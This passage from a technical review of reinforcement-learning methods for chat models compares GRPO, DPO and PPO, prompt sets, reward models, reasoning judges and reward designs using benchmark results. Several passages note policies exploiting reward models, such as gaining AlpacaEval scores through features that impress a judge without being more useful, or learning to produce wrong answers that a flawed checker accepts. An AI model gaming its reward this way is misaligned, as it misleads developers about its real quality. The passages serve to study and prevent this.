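| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prefix only) | −28.7 | −20.8 |
| DPO | −21.1 | 3.7 |
| PPO | 13.4 | −19.4 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 29.0 |

GRPO worked with both models, and both scored higher than the instruct versions that Meta and Alibaba had released. DPO barely improved Llama. All its training pairs came from the untrained model, which won fewer than 2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, so most pairs probably compared a bad output with a worse one. GRPO drew new samples from the model as it trained, so it could build on each improvement. The DPO model also scored only 14.5 on MMLU-Redux, below the 25 that guessing among four options would give, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no readable answer.

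DPO can do well after a warm start. In *BOLT*, where the model had already learned the format and each round used new samples, DPO scored 44.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 37.4 for PPO. Pang and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits from using only the best and worst of eight answers, where errors in the reward model's scores matter least.

PPO's failure on Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain. The version without reasoning also failed, so the reasoning trace was not the cause. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied PPO with a preference reward model to a newer base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, without a separate reasoning trace. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 61.2, although a second judge model gave the trained model only 21.9. They used about 61,000 outputs, nearly the same number as an RLMT run, but with larger batches, a higher sampling temperature and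 a newer reward model. Any of these differences could matter, as could the base model. PPO can clearly work from a base model, and the failed run may have had more to do with its settings than with the algorithm.

Zero training requires no prepared examples, but the final model is weaker. With GRPO, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B reached a chat average of 35.4 after a warm start and 15.6 without one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 34.7 and 29.0. The warm start helped the non-reasoning versions slightly more, raising Llama's final average from 9.8 to 32.1 and Qwen's from 23.5 to 31.0, so most of the benefit seems to come from the teacher's answers rather than its plans.

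### Telling the teacher's contribution apart

A warm start teaches the model the teacher's habits as well as the format. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on long reasoning traces improved models substantially even when the traces covered only problems the models had already mastered. They conclude that such training mainly teaches patterns of behaviour, such as how to structure reasoning, rather than facts.

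Those patterns can limit what the model learns later from reinforcement learning. *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that warm starts with different reasoning patterns can lead to quite different results after the same reinforcement learning. It attributes this to clipping and the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which make it hard for a model to discover new patterns by itself. RLMT's KL penalty is very light, but its short run has a similar effect. A model that learned from Gemini to plan an essay section by section will mostly sample plans of that kind, and reinforcement learning can only choose among the plans the model samples.

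This complicates the comparison between RLMT and standard RLHF. The matched models learned from the same teacher answers, but only the reasoning model also learned from the teacher's plans, so part of its final lead may come from imitation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning version led by 4.4 points on chat after the warm start and by 3.3 after GRPO, so reinforcement learning didn't add to the lead, although it greatly improved both versions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lead grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points. The Qwen base and instruct models differ in the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from strengthening existing traits and how much from new ones learned in either stage.

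The zero runs provide a cleaner comparison because they have no teacher. With GRPO, reasoning first raised chat scores by 5.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains can't come from imitating Gemini, though they might still come from imitating people, since pretraining text includes human-written thoughts and the prefix includes an instruction to plan.

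## Choosing the training prompts and mixing in tasks with checkable answers

RLMT needs no reference answers, so its training prompts could come from almost any collection of requests. Bhaskar and colleagues used WildChat-IF, a set of about 7,500 prompts weighted towards requests from real ChatGPT conversations.

### Three sets of prompts

To test this choice, they repeated the GRPO run on the warm-started reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B with two other prompt sets: UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for preference training, and a random sample of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning collection, which also contains WildChat-IF.

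| Training prompts | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHardV2 | Chat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm start only) | −1.6 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| WildChat-IF | 38.1 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 35.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 35.5 | 47.3 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| Random Tülu 3 sample | 22.2 | 42.7 | 11.5 | 25.5 |

The weakest prompt set raised the chat average by 14 points, and WildChat-IF raised it by 24. Bhaskar and colleagues think UltraFeedback did worse because its prompts are relatively simple. They attribute the Tülu sample's result to its many mathematics problems and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules). They conclude that harder and more conversational prompts help more.

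The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the three sets differ in difficulty, realism and topic. Even the difference in realism is unclear. When Yin and colleagues looked up the sources of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they found that about a third came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Comparing easy and hard WildChat prompts on the same topics would isolate difficulty.

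The evidence that topic matters is better. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on different prompts while keeping the reward model, the algorithm and the number of prompts the same. AlpacaEval scores reached 34.3 with competition mathematics, 47.8 with questions from many academic fields, and 61.2 with UltraFeedback's open-ended requests. Their models did not write a separate reasoning trace, but the result is consistent with the Tülu sample's poor results.

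*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks UltraFeedback prompts by the average reward of ten sampled answers, treating those with low averages as difficult. Training on the hardest quarter gave lower AlpacaEval scores than training on an equal number of easier prompts. This measure is debatable, since a preference reward model's scores are strictly comparable only within one prompt. A low average might also reflect a vague request, or a type of request that the reward model scores badly.

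Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable, and sometimes made it collapse, because the scores became misleading. They therefore took their RLHF prompts from that training data. The reward model in the RLMT experiments was trained mostly on general chat, so it may have scored answers to the Tülu sample's mathematics prompts less reliably.

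### How many prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues also varied the number of WildChat-IF prompts. The chat average was 32.1 with 2,000 prompts, 33.8 with 4,000 and 35.4 with the full set of nearly 8,000. Almost all of this improvement came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 44.1 to 52.3. On WildBench, a quarter of the data produced nearly the whole gain, with a score of 37.7 for 2,000 prompts and 38.1 for the full set.

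More prompts usually mean more training. The full run used each prompt once, and if the smaller runs did the same, the smallest made about a quarter as many updates. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their experiment, where AlpacaEval scores rose from 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. Each run went through its prompts 15 times, so the model with the most prompts also trained the most.

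The intermediate results suggest that the amount of training matters more than the number of different prompts, although they come from single runs. The run with 3,000 prompts reached 46.4 after 30 batches, while the run with 5,000 prompts had reached only 45.1 after 40 batches of the same size. The larger run scored higher only after further training.

### Chat and mathematics in one run

A developer who wants a model to be good at both chat and mathematics can train it on both kinds of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues tried this with the warm-started reasoning and direct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 8,172 mathematics problems that at least one of the models solved in 20% to 80% of 16 attempts, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers earn the same reward. They used a rule to check the mathematics answers and the reward model to score the chat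 answers.

All runs lasted 120 steps. The mixed run alternated between a batch of chat prompts and a batch of mathematics problems.

| Training | Model | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | Direct | 13.0 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| | Reasoning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | Direct | 18.8 | 46.7 | 33.2 |
| | Reasoning | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics, 1:1 | Direct | 21.4 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
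| | Reasoning | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | Direct | 21.5 | 25.3 | −7.4 |
| | Reasoning | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixture almost matched mathematics-only training on MATH-500. The reasoning model scored 0.7 points lower with the mixture, a difference of three to four problems out of 500. It kept 88% of the gain that chat-only training gave it on WildBench, but only 41% of the gain on AlpacaEval.

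The mixed run probably scored lower partly because the mathematics batches did some harm, and not only because it had half as many chat batches. With 2,000 chat prompts and no mathematics, the reasoning model scored 44.1 on AlpacaEval, five points more than with the mixture.

After mixed training, the reasoning model scored 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than the direct model on all three benchmarks. It already led by 2.9 to 9.0 points after the warm start, so mixed training did not create the advantage.

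Training on mathematics alone slightly lowered the reasoning model's chat scores, and training on chat alone raised its MATH-500 score by only 0.6 points. In Yin and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, however, chat training raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 79.2, almost as much as training on mathematics with a rule-based check, which raised it to 79.8. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics.

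They attribute this improvement to better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of the problems. However, their count of reasoning errors included endless repetition and answers that merely restated the problem, so part of the improvement may come from cleaner outputs. A warm start had probably fixed many such faults in the Llama models before Bhaskar and colleagues began reinforcement learning.

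### Which reward for the mathematics half

A preference reward model can score mathematics answers as well as chat, so mixing prompts does not require mixing rewards. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on equal halves of mathematics and chat. One run used a rule-based check for the mathematics, and two used the reward model for everything. On MATH-500, the run with the check scored 81.0, and the other two scored 80.6 and 78.6. On AlpacaEval, the run with the check scored 46.5, and the others scored 52.5 and 54.0. The check thus helped little or not at all in mathematics and lowered the AlpacaEval score by at least six points, though Arena-Hard scores barely differed.

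Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with a much stronger model. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition by 2%. This may be because a preference reward model can distinguish a weak model's good solutions from its bad ones, but not a strong model's. Yin and colleagues' models solved about one AIME problem in eight, whereas the smaller *Nemotron-Cascade* models solved over 70% of the 2025 problems before any reinforcement learning.

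The two kinds of reward also differ in scale. A right answer earns one point more than a wrong one, but the preference scores in the RLMT experiments varied far more. Without an adjustment, the chat prompts could dominate the updates. GRPO's optional division by the group's standard deviation corrects this. Yin and colleagues used PPO and divided the preference scores by 20 instead.

### One stage after another

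Developers can also train on the two kinds of task in sequence. Bhaskar and colleagues applied RLMT to OpenThinker2-7B, which is strong in mathematics because it learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its average on the three chat benchmarks and a creative writing test rose from 37.4 to 40.5. On the same four tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.4 after the usual warm start and RLMT, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.3.

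Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that RLVR followed by RLMT is not enough to produce a model that excels at everything. The experiment is a weak test of that claim, because OpenThinker2 acquired its skill by imitation, not RLVR. The models also had different starting points, since the Qwen models, unlike OpenThinker2, had first learned from Gemini's answers to general requests.

The Korean company NAVER Cloud first trained its model with RLVR and then with RLHF. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the RLHF stage slightly reduced the reasoning ability that the model had gained from RLVR. The company then trained on both at once, with prompts of both kinds in every batch, and kept the gains from each.

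The RLHF stage's settings may have contributed to the loss. The stage used a KL penalty of 0.1, a hundred times the RLMT coefficient, with the model from before RLVR as the reference policy. This penalty discourages every change that RLVR made, including the useful ones.

Wang and colleagues used the reverse order and no KL penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model first with RLHF, then on instructions that a program can check, then on mathematics and code. RLHF raised the model's score from 71.6 to 75.1 on the 2025 AIME and from 56.7 to 67.3 on a programming benchmark, although the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. They attribute these gains to RLHF making the outputs less wordy and repetitive, so that more of the reasoning fitted within the length limit. Mathematics training later raised the AIME score by another 7.9 points and lowered the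 Arena-Hard score by only 2.3.

RLHF badly damaged one skill, following precise instructions such as a word limit. The score on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell from 66.3 to 45.5, and the next stage had to repair the damage.

Yin and colleagues compared training on mathematics first with training on chat first, using equal amounts of training in each stage. The order made only a modest difference. Mathematics first gave 83.2 on MATH-500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval, chat first gave 80.4 and 52.2, and both scored about 80 on Arena-Hard. Both were well below the 61.2 on AlpacaEval that chat training alone had reached with half as much training.

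### Combining both rewards for one answer

In the experiments so far, each output receives either a check or a preference score. Some requests call for both. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of at most 300 words: a program can count the words, but a badly written summary passes as easily as a good one. When they trained only on such checks, Arena-Hard scores dropped. For their reasoning models they therefore changed the reward to

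1 + sigmoid(normalised preference score) if the answer passes, and 0 if it fails.

A passing answer therefore earns between 1 and 2 points. A well-written summary earns more than a poor one, but a summary over the limit earns nothing.

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, apply a similar priority to ranks. Their method sorts the outputs in a group first by whether they pass the check and then by a learned score. With G outputs in the group, the advantage depends only on the rank:

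A = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1).

The best output gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Outputs that tie on both the check and the score each get the average of their ranks.

The four meal plans from the GRPO example show the effect. Suppose a program finds that plans B and D exceed the $60 budget.

| Plan | Score | Within budget | Advantage, ranked by score only | Advantage, G3PO |
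|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | −2.00 | +0.67 |
| B | 5 | No | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| C | 8 | Yes | +0.67 | +2.00 |
| D | 13 | No | +2.00 | −0.67 |

Plan D has the highest score, but G3PO makes it less probable because it exceeds the budget. G3PO still makes plan A more probable even if it meets the budget only by leaving out a dinner. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the check directly affect the advantages. Giving the check strict priority works better in mathematics, where passing means that the final answer is right, than in meal planning, where the budget is only one of several conditions.

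In their experiments, unlike in RLMT, the learned score comes from a process reward model, which judges the steps of the reasoning. The table below shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0 |
| Check only, GRPO | 37.4 |
| Process score only, by rank | 37.1 |
| Weighted sum of both, GRPO (three weightings) | 36.0 to 39.5 |
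| G3PO | 42.1 |

The strict priority of the check probably doesn't explain the improvement, although Pronesti and colleagues credit it. In the best weighted sum, the check counted for 80% and the process score, which runs from 0 to 1, for 20%. A correct output therefore earned at least 0.8 and an incorrect one at most 0.2, so correct outputs already had strict priority. The remaining lead of 2.6 points over this sum more likely comes from using evenly spaced ranks, or from chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single run.

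G3PO also did better than check-only GRPO in medicine, averaging 65.2 against 62.7 on multiple-choice tests. The same models answered 2,242 open-ended medical questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against lists of criteria. G3PO scored 48.1%, check-only training 45.4%, and training on process scores alone 19.1%. The learned score helped here only when combined with the check. For a request that no program can check, such as one for advice, every output in a group has the same status, so G3PO can rank them only by the learned score.

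## Choosing the reward model

When no program can check an answer, the reward model alone determines which outputs become more probable. Bhaskar and colleagues mainly used Skywork-V1, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters. With it, their reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average chat score of 35.4. Replacing it with two other reward models of similar size resulted in scores of 39.0 and 14.8.

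### Scores, verdicts and checklists

A scalar reward model reads a prompt with one answer and outputs one number. This takes little compute, since scoring eight answers requires only eight passes through the model, and GRPO can use the scores directly. But the model can't generate any text before it scores. To check whether a meal plan costs less than $60, for example, it would have to total the prices without writing out the sum.

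A generative reward model, often called a judge, is a language model that still writes text. It usually reads two answers to the same prompt and writes the letter of the better one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the training loss as

−log π(w = l | c, x, a, b),

where c is the judging instruction, x the prompt, a and b the two answers, l the correct letter and w the letter the model writes. Some judges write only the letter. Others reason first, so they can add up the prices and notice the nuts in the pesto.

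GRPO needs a numerical reward for every output, but the judge's verdict is a letter. A common solution is to have the judge compare each output with one other answer from the policy, and to use the probability it assigns to the output's letter as the reward. This works poorly for judges that reason, because their reasoning has usually settled the verdict before they produce the letter. In a related model that reasons and then grades one answer at a time, Wang and colleagues found that 46.0% of these probabilities were above 0.9 and 42.3% were below 0.1, which makes it hard to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

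A checklist breaks the judgment into smaller questions, and a language model answers each one. For the meal plan, the questions might be whether there are five dinners, whether they cost less than $60 and whether any contains nuts. A rubric is similar but often weights the criteria differently. Both make it harder to overlook a condition, but a dull plan that satisfies every item gets full marks unless an item concerns taste.

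Finally, a reward can measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. It takes very little compute, but a good meal plan built around lentils will score badly against a reference plan built around salmon.

### Three scalar models in the same training run

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their GRPO runs on the warm-started versions of Llama-3.1-8B with two other scalar reward models, Skywork-V2 and ArmoRM. Skywork-V2 is newer and was trained on more carefully curated data. ArmoRM is older, and TPO also used it.

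| Reward model | Chat average, direct | Chat average, reasoning | MMLU-Redux, direct | MMLU-Redux, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm start only) | 7.1 | 11.5 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Skywork-V1 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-V2 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 55.6 | 47.7 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 | 58.9 | 54.6 |

The reasoning model did better at chat with all three reward models, but the choice of reward model mattered far more than the reasoning trace. Training with ArmoRM barely improved on the warm start. The reasoning model's AlpacaEval score rose from 29.7 to 43.3, while its WildBench score fell from −1.6 to −5.9 and its creative writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3. WildBench is harder to exploit because it grades each answer against a human-checked rubric. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may therefore come from features that impress a judge without making the answer more useful.

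Such a difference is hard to predict from standard tests of reward models. One such test, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 90.4% for ArmoRM and 92.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, although this Skywork model may be a different release from the one in the RLMT experiments.

Bhaskar and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a strong reward model can improve chat while maintaining other abilities. With Skywork-V2, the reasoning model matched the default version in creative writing and did better on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge (33.7 against 30.3), and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (19.7 against 15.6). But its MMLU-Redux score was 47.7, which was 14 points below the default version's and lower even than with ArmoRM.

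The model probably didn't forget that many facts, since its PopQA score rose during training. MMLU-Redux uses multiple-choice questions, and training on chat may have made the model worse at choosing an option or stating its choice clearly. The problem also occurred with Skywork-V1. With that reward model and the warm start from GPT-4.1-mini, GRPO lowered the reasoning model's MMLU-Redux score from 68.2 to 56.3, while the direct model gained a point. Rewarding good chat answers evidently doesn't preserve the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and the reasoning models have more of that ability to lose.

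### Exact instructions

All the GRPO-trained models did poorly on IFEval, a set of 541 simple requests with constraints such as "do not use commas". The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.0 after the warm start to 36.4 after GRPO, and the direct version fell from 50.5 to 36.8. Across the four starting models, GRPO lowered the score in seven of eight cases. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model, because a preference model has difficulty determining whether an answer meets such a constraint.

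Suppose a user asks for an essay introduction with no commas. One draft has none but sounds choppy, and another reads well but has two. A scalar reward model has learned from comparisons in which clarity and detail usually mattered more than punctuation, so it may score the first draft 6 and the second 8. GRPO would then make the language model more likely to use commas when the user has asked for none.

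A fall of 20 points in the IFEval score suggests that the reward model gives higher scores to qualities that conflict with the constraints, because the IFEval score should stay roughly level if the model only ignored them. Longer answers, for example, offer more opportunities to break a rule. The DPO results fit this explanation, since DPO improved chat less than GRPO did and lowered the IFEval score by more than three points in only one of eight cases.

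*Nemotron-Cascade* reversed a similar drop with programmed checks, so when a few lines of code can check a requirement, for example by counting commas, adding that check is more reliable than looking for a better preference model.

### Teaching a judge to reason

Developers can use RLVR to train the judge because a program can easily check whether the judge picked the same essay as the people who labeled the data, even though no program can check whether an essay is good.

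Chen and colleagues trained their judges in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5 instruct models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They first gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pairs of answers with known labels and had it explain why the preferred answer was better. Supervised fine-tuning on about 8,700 of these explanations taught the judge to reason before giving a verdict. They then trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't.

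The prompt tells the judge to classify each request first. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics or programming, the judge solves the problem and then compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights and applies the rubric to both answers. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and rejected an answer that listed atypical symptoms. A version trained without the explanations chose that answer because its list was clear and comprehensive.

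On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 85.8% to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning without the rubrics or the explanations reached 89.5%. Fine-tuning the same model to output only the verdict gave 90.9%, so reasoning made little difference on this test. Reasoning helped more on RM-Bench (79.1% against 75.4%) and RMB (73.0% against 65.9%).

Think-RM, another judge of this type, also trains first on long reasoning traces, then with reinforcement learning that uses a rule to check its verdicts. Its reasoning does not have to follow a prescribed rubric.

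### More accurate judges can train worse policies

These tests use fixed pairs of answers, but the policy changes during training, so the judge may have to compare kinds of answers it has never seen. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) investigated the consequences for creative writing.

They first trained a large judge, called Gold, on pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as better. Gold's choices matched the votes on 79% of pairs it had not trained on. They then used Gold's labels on other pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one judge through supervised fine-tuning to output only a letter, and another through GRPO to reason first. Finally, they used the smaller judges to train policies through DPO on freshly sampled pairs of stories, and Gold rated the results.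 The policies wrote their stories without a reasoning trace.

The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, but the policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Across all eight, their peaks averaged 126 Elo points higher, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

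A similar reversal occurred between two versions of the same reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest an explanation that they did not test. Because GRPO rewards only the verdict, a judge may learn reasoning that works for the stories in its training data but becomes unreliable when the policy's stories change.

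The seven-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence against reasoning judges than it appears. Gold is itself an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups, it preferred the answer-only group's story in just 42. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. Gold's ratings are also not a safe measure of quality, since in one setting 94% of the answer-only group's stories began with the same line.

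The judge's size had a clearer effect. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge produced an average rating of 1,630 over the run's five best checkpoints, compared with 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. A judge larger than the policy can be worth the extra compute, at least by Gold's ratings.

### Rewards from rankings

Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) is meant to make better use of judges that reason. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative one on the same preference data. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but using its probabilities as rewards improved the policy only slightly more than using the scalar model did. They concluded that the reward should come from the ranking instead.

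In the first version of RRC, the judge compares every output in a group with every other, and the reward is

r(x, o) = 0.1 × (number of other outputs that o beats).

If the judge ranks the four meal plans from the GRPO example in order of their scores, plan D beats the other three and gets 0.3, C gets 0.2, B gets 0.1 and A gets 0.

Judges can contradict themselves, so Wang and colleagues also tested asking for eight verdicts on each pair and taking the majority. The majority verdicts can still form a cycle. Suppose D beats B by seven votes to one, C beats D by six to two, and B beats C by five to three. The method accepts the results with the largest majorities first, so it ranks D above B and C above D, then discards B's narrow win over C because it contradicts that order.

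Within a group, the number of wins reflects only the order of the outputs, although Wang and colleagues argue that it reflects how much better one output is than another. Once the ranking has no cycles, eight outputs always have 7, 6, 5 wins and so on down to 0, however much they differ. A trivial difference can therefore produce as strong a signal as a large one, as with the evenly spaced ranks of G3PO.

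The second version compares each output with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, and counts how many the output beats. This count can show how much better one output is than another. With eight anchors, for example, plans C and D might each beat seven, B six and A only one. The anchors come from a fixed reference policy, so the standard stays the same during training. But if the policy being trained improves until its outputs beat all the anchors, they all get the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

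Using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only when there are few anchors. Comparing eight outputs with each other takes 28 comparisons, but comparing them with eight anchors, as in the main experiments, takes 64. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that training took 10.6 hours with anchors, 13.2 hours without them, and 8.2 hours with a scalar reward model.

Counting wins scored higher on AlpacaEval than the probability method did with the same number of judge queries, so the benefit doesn't come simply from querying the judge more often. Counting wins scored 36.4 within the group and 35.8 with anchors, while the probability method scored 30.1 or 32.8, depending on how it combined the verdicts.

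### Scoring two answers at a time

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons but keeps numerical scores. For tasks without checkable answers, its judge reads two outputs, reasons about them and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Like the pairwise judge in TPO, it judges every pair in both orders. An output's reward is the average of all the scores it receives.

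For four meal plans, this takes 12 judgments, and each plan receives six scores. Plan C might get 8 and 8 next to plan A, 7 and 6 next to B, and 5 and 5 next to D, for an average of 6.5. Unlike a count of wins, the average depends on how much C lost to D by. The number of judgments grows quickly, to 56 for eight outputs. Picking one output at random and comparing only that one with the others reduces this to 14.

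Aggarwal and colleagues tested the full method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that can answer directly or reason first. They also used this model as the judge, without training it to judge, and compared it with two 8-billion-parameter scalar models. All runs used real user requests from WildChat.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, direct | AlpacaEval 2, reasoning | Arena-Hard (hard prompts), direct | Arena-Hard (hard prompts), reasoning |
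|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.8 | 37.5 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Skywork-V2 | 34.9 | 43.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, scoring in pairs | 41.4 | 43.9 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Training with the small judge gave the best score in every column, though its lead over Skywork-V2 on AlpacaEval was under a point when the policy reasoned first. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, training with the scalar models lowered the reasoning policy's score. However, like the small judge, both benchmarks use a language model to compare two answers, so they may favour a policy trained that way.

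This result doesn't contradict the one from Raychev and colleagues, who compared reasoning judges with judges that also read two stories but output only a letter. Aggarwal and colleagues compared a reasoning judge with scalar models trained on other data. Neither experiment isolates the effect of reasoning.

### Checklists and reference answers

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with three that other researchers had trained from the same starting points. Two come from BLEUBERI, which rewards similarity to reference answers, measured by BLEU. The third comes from RLCF, in which a language model scores outputs against a checklist also written by a language model. The table shows averages over the three chat benchmarks and a creative writing test. The models in the last two columns were trained with Skywork-V1 and GRPO.

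| Starting model | Other reward | Preference reward, direct | Preference reward, reasoning (RLMT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.6 (BLEUBERI) | 19.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 (BLEUBERI) | 30.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.1 (RLCF) | 42.0 | 48.3 |

(Bhaskar and colleagues print an average of 30.2 for RLMT on Qwen2.5-7B, but the four scores they list average 35.3.)

Bhaskar and colleagues attribute RLMT's lead over BLEUBERI and RLCF to its strong reward model. The direct models are a better test because they don't benefit from a reasoning trace, and they still lead by 8 to 11 points. But Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated the finished BLEUBERI and RLCF models without retraining them on RLMT's prompts and settings, so differences in data and training could explain part of the gap.

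Another problem with the comparison to RLCF is that the RLMT model had learned from Gemini's plans and answers before reinforcement learning. This warm start alone raised its average from 29.8 to 33.6, above RLCF's 32.1, though the gain came from creative writing. On the chat benchmarks alone, RLCF's model scored 24.7, while the RLMT model scored 21.1 after the warm start and 39.2 after training with the preference reward.

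None of the four tests focuses on exact constraints, where checklists should be most useful and where the preference reward did badly. A comparison on IFEval, with the same prompts and algorithm for every reward, would better show when to choose a checklist.

### What to test before trusting a reward model

Checking how often a reward model agrees with people is a sensible first test, but the answers it judges should come from the policy it will train. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter mathematics judge, each on answers from a different model. The copy trained on the policy's own answers raised the policy's average on five competitions to 43.4%. The other two copies led to averages of 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% reached with the judge without training, even though all three had become more accurate on answers like those they trained on. A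 developer could sample several answers per prompt from the starting model, have people compare them, and repeat the test with answers from later in training.

The kind of error matters as well as the rate. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues tested checkers for complex mathematical answers on a set of difficult cases. A small language model agreed with people in 83% of the cases and a rule-based checker in only 6%. The rule-based figure was so low partly because the set consisted of cases where that checker disagreed with o3. Yet training with the small model lowered the policy's average score from 13.3 to 9.5, while training with the rule-based checker raised it to 16.3. About one in six of the answers the small model accepted was wrong, and a policy can learn to produce more answers of that kind.

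The developer can find such errors before training by scoring pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. For the meal plan, the developer could swap one safe ingredient for nuts, raise the total from $58 to $64, or add a redundant paragraph. If the score doesn't fall, training will not discourage the flaw. For a judge that compares answers, the developer should also reverse their order and check whether the verdict changes.

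The most direct test of a candidate reward model is a trial training run. It can be small, since RLMT achieved nearly all of its WildBench gain with 2,000 prompts, but a very short run can miss a later decline. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320. The developer should evaluate several checkpoints with a judge from another model family, and include tests such as IFEval and MMLU-Redux that measure abilities the reward may neglect. Someone should also read a sample of the outputs, because ratings alone would not reveal that nearly every story opens with the same line.

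## Whether to score the reasoning as well as the answer

A developer who has chosen a reward model still has to decide what text it should score. RLMT removes the reasoning trace and scores only the answer, which trains the trace indirectly. A developer could also score the trace, either together with the answer or separately.

### The case for scoring only the answer

*Thinking LLMs* gives several reasons for hiding the thoughts from the judge. Datasets for training reward models contain answers and comparisons between answers, but not the thoughts behind them. Human thoughts are hard to collect, and it isn't clear that the thoughts people find useful would help a language model. The user also receives only the answer, and raising a score for the thoughts may not improve it.

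Good traces are also hard to recognise. The $64 meal plan would be a mistake in an answer, but in a trace it is a useful step towards a cheaper plan. A reward model trained only on finished answers may give a low score to such a trace and a high score to a polished one that adds nothing to the answer.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested joint scoring on the warm-started reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 36.4 across seven benchmarks when the reward model scored the trace and the answer together, compared with 42.1 when it scored only the answer. The matching model without reasoning averaged 40.5, so scoring the trace lowered the average by more than reasoning had raised it.

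The score on ArenaHardV2 was 9.2 instead of 15.9. IFBench improved from 15.6 to 18.0, and MMLU-Redux barely changed. The averages imply that the other four benchmarks (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2, creative writing and PopQA) fell by about 36 points in total.

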